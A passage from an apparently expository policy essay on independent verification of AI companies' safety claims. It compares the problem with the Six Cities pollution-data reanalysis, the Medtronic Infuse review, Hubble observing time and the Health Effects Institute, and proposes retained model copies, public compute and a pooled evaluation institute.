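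The owners in those cases agreed under pressure. Harvard faced demands from industry and Congress, and Medtronic faced a Senate inquiry as well as criticism from surgeons. Drug companies also have to give regulators detailed trial data before they can sell a new drug, so the records exist and are reasonably well organised. US law puts no comparable duty on AI companies. Even if one agreed to open its training records, an outsider might have trouble understanding them.

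Timing is a bigger problem for AI than it was for air pollution. The Six Cities data were as informative in 2000 as in 1997 because the participants' histories hadn't changed, but a closed model may no longer be available after three years. The first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came about eight months after the test's release, and many Hubble users wait longer than that between applying for time and getting their observations. Annual proposal rounds would therefore suit a study of training methods much better than a test of the latest model.

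Companies could allow slower checks by keeping a fixed copy of each closed model available to evaluators after replacing it. The results would come too late for most of that model's users, but they could still show whether the company's safety claims had been accurate. That would help people decide how far to trust its claims about the next model.

Public compute also needs more frequent investment than a telescope does. Astronomers have been using Hubble since 1990 and still request several times the observing time available. NSF's task force pointed out that supercomputers quickly become obsolete and need to be replaced. It compared the fastest machines to a "time machine" because they let researchers solve problems without waiting years for better computers. An AI cluster would give evaluators this advantage only as long as the government kept buying new chips.

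The Health Effects Institute's funding arrangement might not work as well for AI. The EPA and the car makers often wanted different answers, so each had a reason to watch for bias towards the other. With AI, the government may want a favourable result as much as the companies do. The roles were also reversed in the Six Cities case, where a university held the data and industry demanded the check. An AI company would also have trade secrets to protect.

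Even so, a similar institute could pool money from several AI companies and the government, then choose the evaluators itself. No company would pay directly for its own test or be able to replace a team whose findings it disliked. The institute could commission university groups to check particular claims, as Yale did with Infuse, instead of waiting for proposals. It would need staff, secure facilities and agreements with the companies before it needed a large cluster.
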